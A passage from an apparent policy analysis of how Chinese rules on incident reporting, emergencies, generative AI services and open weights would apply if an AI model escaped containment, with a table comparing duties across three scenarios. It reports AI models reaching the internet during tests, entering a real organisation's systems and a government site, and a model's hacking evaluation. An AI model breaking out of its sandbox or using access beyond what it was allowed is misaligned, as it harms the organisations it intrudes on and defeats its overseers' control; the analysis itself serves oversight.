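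A reporting threshold based on harm is poorly suited to loss of control, because a harmless escape can reveal the same weakness as a harmful one. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for that reason. Under its rules, the CAC encourages outside organisations and individuals to report major incidents, but it does not ask developers to report near misses.

Even if the model caused serious harm, it is uncertain whether the developer would have to report it. Under the rules, a report should include leads on the likely attacker and the weaknesses it exploited, which suggests that the drafters were mostly thinking of victims. The victim would report an attack by an unknown hacker, and the developer's own network might be undamaged. I expect the developer's lawyers would advise it to report anyway, since that could earn it leniency. The duty is weaker still if the victim is foreign,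 such as Hugging Face, because the harm to China's own society and economy might be slight.

The deadlines also depend on the developer noticing what happened. Anthropic discovered that its models had reached the internet during tests only when it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs, 衡宇 reports. In one of those runs, a model had got into a real organisation's systems. The CAC's rules do not require developers to do such a review. Outsiders cannot count on hearing promptly either. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-insurance statistics site in June 2026, and OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September by emailing a public address, according to China Central Television.

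If a model stole data, another set of procedures might apply. MIIT's trial emergency plan for data security counts the illegal acquisition of data as an incident if it harms an organisation's lawful interests, even without a wider effect on society. A model that copied files from an industrial or telecoms company could therefore meet MIIT's definition of an incident without meeting the CAC's.

### What the national emergency plan adds

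The party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. The full text, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed, mentions "AI safety" (人工智能安全) once, in a long list of things that local governments and ministries should monitor, along with the weather, animal diseases and unusual movements in finance. Developers have no matching duty to supply information. AI is not listed in any of the plan's four classes of emergency, which are natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents. Zhang and colleagues treat the plan's mention of AI as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, but the text supports a narrower reading.

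The plan would most likely cover an escaped model as a cybersecurity or data security incident, which it classes as an accident, like a factory fire or an oil spill. The CAC, acting under its party name, would coordinate the response to a major incident.

The plan applies more widely than the reporting rules in one important way, because an emergency is a sudden event that causes *or may cause* serious harm to society. The organisation involved must immediately try to contain it, report truthfully to the local authorities and keep them informed. Anyone else who learns of an emergency must report it too, for example by calling the police on 110. If a model had copied itself onto servers across several provinces without damaging anything, the reporting rules might not apply, but the plan arguably would.

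Two other provisions suit a case like that. Officials must immediately report an event that could grow into a major emergency, even if it is below the usual thresholds. They should also "decisively" raise the level of response to extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous. Early evidence of a spreading model would probably be ambiguous, so an official who waited for proof of damage could easily act too late.

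The plan has four colours of warning, from blue to red, and four levels of national response, but leaves the thresholds to ministries and more specialised plans. It requires the organisation involved to report immediately but sets no deadline in hours. After the most serious emergencies, the central authorities investigate the causes and publish a report. Punishment depends on existing laws. The escape of the Hangzhou company's model into a single server would almost certainly be too small to trigger any of these measures.

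### If the model is already a public service

Now suppose the same model runs a chatbot on file with the CAC and breaks into the server while carrying out a user's ordinary request. The CAC then knows which company runs the chatbot. Under the generative AI measures, it can inspect the company or, after a serious violation, suspend the service.

The duty to report hardly changes, because the measures require reports only of unlawful content or use, and this escape involves neither. The company would still have to rely on the general incident rules to know whether to report. The filing gives officials more ways to pressure the company once they know about the escape, but it does little to help them find out about it.

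### If a stranger runs the published weights

K3 is the best example of the other variation. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and later published its weights, the trained parameters that let others run it on their own machines. Frontier could then test K3 without Moonshot's involvement.

If a hobbyist in Chengdu ran such a model at home and it broke into a company's server, the generative AI measures would not apply to the hobbyist, who offers no service. The incident rules might, since they count a network's owner or manager as an operator. The developer would probably have no obligations. Publishing weights is not clearly the same as offering a service, and the developer could not switch off the hobbyist's copy anyway. If the hobbyist lived abroad, Chinese regulators would have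 little practical power over the person or the copy.

| Duty or power | Unreleased model | Filed public service | Published weights, run by a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC filing and assessment | None | Completed before launch | None, unless the stranger offers a public service in China |
| Ethics review | Yes, by the developer's committee | Yes, for further development | Developer's earlier work only; probably not a private individual |
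| Report unlawful content or use | None | Yes, but the escape may be neither | None, unless the stranger offers a public service in China |
| Report a serious, harmful incident | Victim; developer uncertain | Victim; developer more likely | Victim; possibly the stranger |
| Report a harmless escape to the state | No clear duty | No clear duty | No clear duty |
| Contain an emergency | Developer | Developer | Stranger; the developer cannot reach the copy |
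| Suspend the service | No service to suspend | Yes, for serious breaches | No way to recall the copies |

There is a good case for making the developer test a model before publication. The developer knows the model best, and publication is the last moment when anyone can hold back every copy. In the British and American government test, K3 completed an attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it initial access, TechInformed reports. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, may therefore have overstated K3's abilities when he called it "a very good hacking model" because it lacked the guardrails of its American rivals. But a later open model could be much better at hacking, and its developer could not withdraw the copies already published.

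Making the developer answer for everything a stranger does with an open model would go too far, because the stranger decides which tools and accounts the model can use and may have removed its safeguards. Open models are also useful for defence. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to analyse the July intrusion because more restricted American models were less helpful. It would be fairer to require the developer to test the model before publication, including with its safeguards removed, and to hold the person running it responsible for the access it has. Chinese rules do not yet divide responsibility this way.

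### The gap between the plan and the launch

Ethics committees approve a project before it starts, and the CAC assesses a service shortly before the public can use it. A developer usually discovers what a model can do between these two reviews, by running tests like OpenAI's. Moving the CAC's assessment a few weeks earlier would not help much, because its questions are about content. Regulators would need to require a test for evasion before the developer gives a model powerful tools, even for internal use.

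### Could officials act without a specific rule?

The best defence of the present system is that Chinese officials rarely need a precise rule to stop a company. The Cybersecurity Law lets provincial and national authorities summon the head of a network operator when they find a serious security risk, before any harm occurs. In 2018 the CAC had app stores block Toutiao for three weeks, long before it had rules on algorithms. If the CAC told an executive that an experiment was too dangerous, the executive would probably stop it without asking which legal provision applied. Officials can also adapt informal supervision faster than they can change a rule, which is useful while nobody knows how to test well for evasion.

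This defence is convincing once officials know about an escape, particularly if the developer is a large company that already deals with the CAC, but it is much weaker before then. Anyone could see what Toutiao showed its readers, but only the people running a private test can see how a model behaves in it, and even they may miss something. A small laboratory or a university may have no regular contact with the CAC.

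Other developers also learn little from informal supervision. If the CAC privately told one company to fix its sandbox, a competitor could still make the same mistake. Zeng Yi told China Central Television that companies' self-regulation is not enough, partly because they do not fully understand the latest risks. He wants neutral bodies between government and industry to find problems that companies have missed. METR's work at OpenAI shows that such an investigation is possible, but OpenAI invited the investigators and could redact non-public information from their report. A Chinese developer that wanted to keep an escape quiet would have no clear duty to invite investigators.
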